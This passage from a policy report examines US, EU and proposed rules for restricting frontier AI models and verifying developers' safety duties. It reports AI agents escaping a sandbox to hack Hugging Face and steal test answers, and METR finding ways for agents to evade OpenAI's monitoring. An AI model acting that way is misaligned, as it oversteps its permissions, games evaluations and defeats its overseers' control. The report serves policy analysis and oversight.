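Rozenshtein relates the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks says that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He says that Anthropic refused and that the export controls were a last resort. Anthropic's published accounts mention no such request and describe a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws.

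The case for caution depends on the fact that officials could not know on 12 June how easily Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. The underlying model was very good at writing exploits, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if they were easy to bypass, Fable could pose risks that would prompt intervention in other technologies. One narrow jailbreak doesn't prove that they were, but it could have been the first of several. A suspension is also reversible, unlike a large data theft.

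The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, credits the controls with keeping the models from adversaries such as China. The controls may keep the models' strongest abilities from these adversaries, but the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also do the work in the Amazon report.

Critics also objected to how the government reached its decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that nobody reported an expert evaluation behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government could not have used the classified test in the executive order, since agencies had until 1 August to develop it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the ban chaotic and says it might preview how the administration would regulate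 AI.

Some suspected a political motive for the June export controls. The Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court later struck down the blacklisting, but that ruling does not show why officials imposed the controls.

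The government's concern was reasonable on 12 June, but it could easily have been checked. Anthropic had already confirmed that day that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described, and CAISI could have run the same comparison before the letter went out. The order was also far broader than the problem. Rozenshtein warns that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak. However, most of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product. The government lifted the controls after a fix for one technique, which suggests that it found nothing much worse or came to accept the remaining risk.

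### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the legal basis for the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

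The larger problem is that US export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who uses a hosted model gets answers but never receives the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

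The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, which an engineer can laboriously convert into readable source code. The rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the US as an export, so the possibility of copying a model may not be enough to make access to it an export. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

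Export law fits a model's weights much better than the answers the model produces, but the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The government therefore has the clearest authority over weights that a company keeps on its own servers, and probably the least over weights that anyone can download.

### Early access and licensing in practice

The next major release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with the commerce secretary on 24 June. Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman told employees that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

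When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The executive order supports this description. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory licence would have needed a statute, and the order invoked none.

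Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the official description is misleading. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center in August, gives the fuller argument. A company asked to delay a model knows what happened to Anthropic, so the export controls act as a threat even if nobody mentions them. Conner also worries that a president could secretly favour one developer over another, or give one political party early access. The Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, independently described a "licensing system in disguise".

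OpenAI's compliance is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so it might have agreed to a delay anyway. The administration's allies were also divided. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned against departing from a pro-innovation strategy. A clearer test would be whether the government acted against a developer that declined a request and released its model on schedule. If it did not, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

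The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised the secrecy, and in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share a covered model with foreign governments. Sharing matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

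Foreign users have even less influence over these decisions than American ones, and the June directive made no exception for allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the order and the directive are taking decisions about who may use frontier models out of open politics.

### The EU's powers

The EU has published its rules and given developers more procedural protection. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation.

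Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can ask for a systemic risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses any of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's main weakness is that it requires developers to reduce cyber risks but, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out in April, neither the Act nor its guidance specifies by how much. In a case like Fable 5's, the Commission and the developer could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate.

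The procedure could also be slow. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to negotiate access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June, about two months after the launch. The Commission can now compel access, but if a developer contests each step, the procedure could still take longer than criminals need to exploit a jailbreak.

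### Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered blocks

On 10 June, two days before the directive, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to require independent safety tests and allow the government to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, disagreements with Anthropic held up a Senate bill, partly because the company opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models.

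A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

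This threshold would exclude most of the crime that AI currently assists. It would take about 40 frauds as large as the deepfake video call in Hong Kong to cause $1 billion in losses, and a scam of that kind may not count as a cyberattack. The activity described in the Amazon report would almost certainly have fallen short too. A jailbreak that let many criminals attack hospitals or banks could qualify, but the department would have to prove before the attacks that the danger was imminent.

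Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would still have to consider the danger when deciding whether the threshold was met, but the instruction to consider the harm from a block favours the developer.

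The draft would also bar any other agency from suspending a model, and would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July with stricter rules for evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Its head of federal affairs said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

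Anthropic has an interest in making models hard to block, but a hearing before an independent judge would have addressed the main complaints about the June directive. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence for a few days but would have to justify a longer suspension in court.

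### How the powers compare

The table includes the export-control letter, which is separate from the early-access framework but gives the government a way to enforce its requests.

| | US export-control letter | US early-access framework | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce decides that access needs a licence | The NSA classes a model as covered and the developer takes part | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk in the EU | An imminent risk above the bill's damage or injury threshold |
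| Evidence | No public evidence in June | A classified test of hacking ability | The developer's documents and, if needed, the AI Office's own tests | A detailed case that persuades a federal court |
| Speed | Immediate | Access up to 30 days before release to other partners | No fixed deadline for a decision | Depends on the court |
| Appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | The order creates no enforceable rights | The developer can respond first, then go to the EU courts | A judge decides before any block |
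| Foreign developers | Little reach over models built abroad | Only if they volunteer | Covered if they offer a model in the EU | Hard to enforce against a company with no US business |
| Open-weight models | Exempts widely available software | Useful only before release | Covers the most capable; cannot recall downloads | Could stop a release but not recall downloads |

US powers are weakest over Chinese open-weight models, which no provider can monitor. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A smaller laboratory could publish a dangerous model and remain exempt.

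Existing law may not offer much more. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain.

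One point at which governments can intervene is the hardware needed to train a model. Just Security's April article proposes licensing very large training runs and letting regulators pause a release if tests show that the model exceeds a set threshold. For open-weight models, a pause before release works better than a power to withdraw, because regulators cannot recall the weights once they are public. A pause may also avoid an objection to an earlier California bill, which critics said would discourage open-source development by requiring developers to be able to shut down a model after release. But a pause binds only developers within the regulator's jurisdiction.

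### Buying time for defenders

The main argument for delaying a model is that defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals get it. The June executive order reflects this idea by directing agencies to help select partners for early access and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

The argument assumes that attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere and that the restriction keeps the model away from them. Neither is certain. Reports emerged in April that unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview despite its restricted release. The time gained also cannot exceed the shorter of two periods:

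*time gained* ≤ the smaller of (length of the restriction, time until an equivalent model is freely available)

Defenders also need access during the delay, and enough time to install fixes as well as write them. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each week. The share fixed after *w* weeks is 1 − 0.9ʷ:

| Delay | Share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| 19 days, the length of Fable 5's suspension | 25% |
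| 30 days, the maximum early access under the order | 36% |
| 20 weeks, roughly the lead that Mythos Preview's partners had | 88% |

The 10% figure is invented, and real repair rates vary greatly. But at any similar rate, a delay of a few weeks leaves most flaws unfixed. The delay is more useful if defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first.

The June suspension met these conditions poorly. Other models could already do the work described in the Amazon report, so the suspension gained no time there. It could have gained some time for Mythos 5's stronger abilities, but the directive also took the model away from defenders. Mythos 5's partners lost access for two weeks, although they could presumably still use Mythos Preview. A restriction designed to help defenders would have closed only the public version and kept the partners' access.

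A more general objection is that competitors catch up too quickly for delays to matter. A Lawfare article calls chip export controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because China's AI developers narrowed the gap during three years of tightening restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The article suggests that denying China the technology may have sped up its progress.

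The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence for that. They measure popularity, which depends heavily on price, and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have progressed with unrestricted chips. The measured lag of roughly four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking is more relevant. It makes a permanent restriction on one company's model pointless, but a delay of a month or two could still be useful. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, similarly defends chip controls as a way to gain time rather than a lasting solution.

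Restricting access may also slow imitation. A developer that wants to distil a hosted model needs to send it a huge number of requests, which it can't do without access. If distillation explains much of how open models catch up, delaying a model's public release would also delay the equivalent open model. The delay would have little effect if competitors make most of their progress independently.

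## Obligations that an outsider can check

Governments more often require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents than block a model, which they rarely do. These duties can reduce crime only if developers carry them out, and outsiders often can't tell whether they do. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked another company, California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the state's AI safety law, according to the news site Mission Local.

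### Rewriting a vague duty

An outsider can check a duty that has five parts: a defined act, a standard for judging whether the company did it well enough, a record, a verifier with access to that record, and a consequence for failure. A duty to "test for misuse" barely has the first. A developer could satisfy it by asking a model for ransomware once and noting the refusal. A checkable version for hacking might look like this:

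| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Act | Before releasing a model or changing its safeguards, the developer makes 300 attempts at a set list of attack tasks with the safeguards on |
| Standard | No attempt completes a task |
| Record | The developer keeps every prompt, answer and score for five years, with the exact model version, harness and token budget |
| Verifier | An assessor approved by the regulator can read all the records and rescores 60 chosen at random |
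| Consequence | After a failed test, the developer fixes the safeguards and retests before release; for missing or false records, it pays a fine based on its turnover |

The numbers are invented, but a regulator could choose them by calculation. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts put the success rate of similar attacks below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the developer had falsified 5% of the records, the chance that a random sample of 60 would include at least one false record is:

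1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Passing the test would not prove that a model was safe. If all the test tasks were public, developers could train their models to refuse only those, so the assessor should be able to add new ones.

The tasks and the pass mark also have to be agreed on before the first audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It argues that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in order, and that audits and comparable reports depend on earlier steps the blueprint leaves out.

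### What the main rules require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most of the US state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. Two of those laws are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows in January 2027. The table applies the five parts to both laws, the EU's rules and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

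| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US accord | Digital Services Act audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Test models that pose systemic risk, including by attacking them; reduce the risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Much the same as SB 53 | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, adopt technical controls | Yearly audit of the largest platforms |
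| Standard | State of the art, with risk limits the developer sets | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Each company's minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 | The Act's duties on platforms |
| Record | Framework and model reports for the AI Office | Published framework and model reports | Published framework and model reports | A roadmap for the controls | Published audit report and the platform's response |
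| Verifier | The AI Office; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | None with routine access | A new state office, without routine audits | An auditor the company hires, due by 31 December 2026 | An audit firm the platform pays, with a right to data and premises |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None | 6% of worldwide turnover |
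| Cyber misuse | The Code lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess | Only catastrophic attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Much the same as SB 53 | Controls against models that hack systems on their own | Illegal content on the platform, not a model's hacking ability |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None | None for cyber incidents |

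The EU's rules for AI models come closest to having all five parts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the AI Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while its Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. But the Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Even those who sign the Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have the money and technical expertise to check the results.

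SB 53 is weaker. It requires developers to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this "disclosure of intentions". The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

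Another weakness of a law that holds developers to their own promises is that it gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. Nolan (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53's defenders see it as a first step. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check. This is a sensible start when nobody knows which rules work. However, governments have to do the checking, and Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its ability to do so.

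The White House accord sets firm dates, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never reported. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this kind of self-regulation as a positive step that leaves other questions open.

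Audits under the Digital Services Act have the strongest verifier, but they cover few of the relevant companies. The audit duty applies to a site that distributes AI models only if the site has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which began on 2 December 2026 as an addition to the AI Act, is easier to check than most of these duties. An inspector can submit a picture of a consenting adult and see what the app returns. General image models are harder to judge because their safeguards may stop some requests and not others. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but an inspector would need legal permission to test for those. Breaching one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

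For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. A company might still obey SB 53 to protect its reputation, but it is unlikely to delay a release just to avoid the fine.

### The attack that OpenAI may not have had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

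Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the state laws may not have applied. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Of the four kinds of incident, three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is arguable, because the agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task.
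- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This was probably true, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

A California emergency services official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena object that a state often can't tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous without the information a report would provide. Even a mandatory report need contain little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking ability or a failure of safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. In urgent cases, a developer could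 send a brief notice first and the details later.

California's emergency services office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because reports of every failed jailbreak would make the serious ones harder to spot. Developers could report minor incidents in batches, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent events.

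According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time.

Ordinary cybercrime is even less likely to qualify. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude to steal over a terabyte of data, but the state laws would almost certainly not have required a report, because the thefts caused no known injuries and the model did not deceive Anthropic. The public knows about the thefts because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

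### Outside assessors

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which are among the first things a regulator would want to know.

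Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced broader access for assessors. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
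| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR has the stronger position at Anthropic, though Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights. OpenAI has more assessors, who may notice different problems. But an agreed scope can leave out awkward subjects, as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

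Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners report to a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Still, in its October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (misalignment means models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even narrow redactions can leave outsiders with too favourable an impression.

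Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited assessments, so it would gain from an accreditation rule, but the concern is reasonable. If a developer can choose among several auditors, it may pick the most lenient, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by barring firms from auditing a platform to which they recently sold related services, and by limiting how many years a firm can audit the same platform, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator could remove more of the conflict by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers.

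### Harnesses and modified models

Most of these duties fall on the company that trained the model. When someone else builds a harness around it or alters an open-weight copy, there may be nobody required to assess the result. The EU's one-third compute rule for modifiers doesn't apply to harnesses, and its threshold is far too high to cover someone who only removes a model's refusals.

Riegler and colleagues look for the missing duty in three EU laws, each of which places responsibility on whoever controls the finished product. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of its whole product, including open-source parts made by others. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as a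 manufacturer.

Riegler and colleagues find the AI Act a poor fit for harness builders. A company may build a harness for its own tests and never put it on the market, so the provider's duties might not apply. The rule on modification is also written for changes to a high-risk system, which an open-weight general-purpose model may not be. The duties on general-purpose models stay with the original developer, and companies that build on those models have lighter duties, mostly about information.

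The Cyber Resilience Act covers whether a product is secure against attack but doesn't address what its owner can do to others with it, so a hacking tool with excellent security could comply.

Contracts are unlikely to fill the gap. Riegler and colleagues cite research on an "accountability horizon", which means that a company in a supply chain knows little about anyone beyond its own suppliers and customers. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know who uses it.

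Riegler and colleagues leave it to regulators to decide who should pay when a harness causes harm. One option is to require the assessment from anyone who supplies a harness or a modified model to others. Criminal sellers such as Trim would ignore this requirement, but a code repository or model platform could ask for the assessment before listing a tool. The assessment would give the platform a better basis for its decision than the title the uploader chose.

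### Whether these duties change conduct

Most of the rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It will be anonymised, so outsiders may struggle to match it to events they know about.

So far, enforcement has mostly followed public disclosure of an attack. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states made requests. Duball reports a class action in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. These actions may reveal a lot, but they began only because the companies involved disclosed the attack.

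Voluntary disclosure is incomplete. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems. But Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could make companies' voluntary promises legally enforceable. If a company tells customers that an auditor checks its models and no audit takes place, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, but this is not evidence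 that it has made any changes.

The clearest change came from an outside assessment that no law required. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR describes three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error, when the tests began. OpenAI closed that gap within months and now monitors every such run for its most capable models, though the Hugging Face attack gave it another strong reason to do so. The change concerns OpenAI's own agents, not criminal customers.

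A similar assessment for cybercrime could examine how quickly a provider acts on abuse. If providers had to record when they first flagged an account and when they closed it, an assessor could calculate the delay for a random sample of cases without publishing any customer's conversations.

### Box-ticking and cost

Companies may meet a duty on paper without reducing any risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that if developers have to report only what their risk assessments find, they have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments. Minimum requirements for the assessments would help, and so would judging results as well as paperwork. For example, an assessor could attack the safeguards instead of only reading the policy that describes them.

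Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. An audit that costs $500,000 a year would take 5% of revenue at a company with $10 million in annual revenue, but 0.0025% at one with $20 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports critics' fear that the law would burden developers unduly, although the law's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack. The request may be sincere, but OpenAI can also afford stricter rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

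Removing safeguards from open-weight models costs very little, and exempting every small developer would leave out the people who do it. A lighter duty could apply to anyone who publishes a modified version of a model with strong hacking skills. The tests would probably cost at most a few hundred dollars for a typical model, so most of the expense would be paying someone independent to confirm the results. If a regulator audited a random tenth of small developers each year, a $500,000 audit would cost an average of $50,000 per developer, and no developer could be sure of avoiding one.
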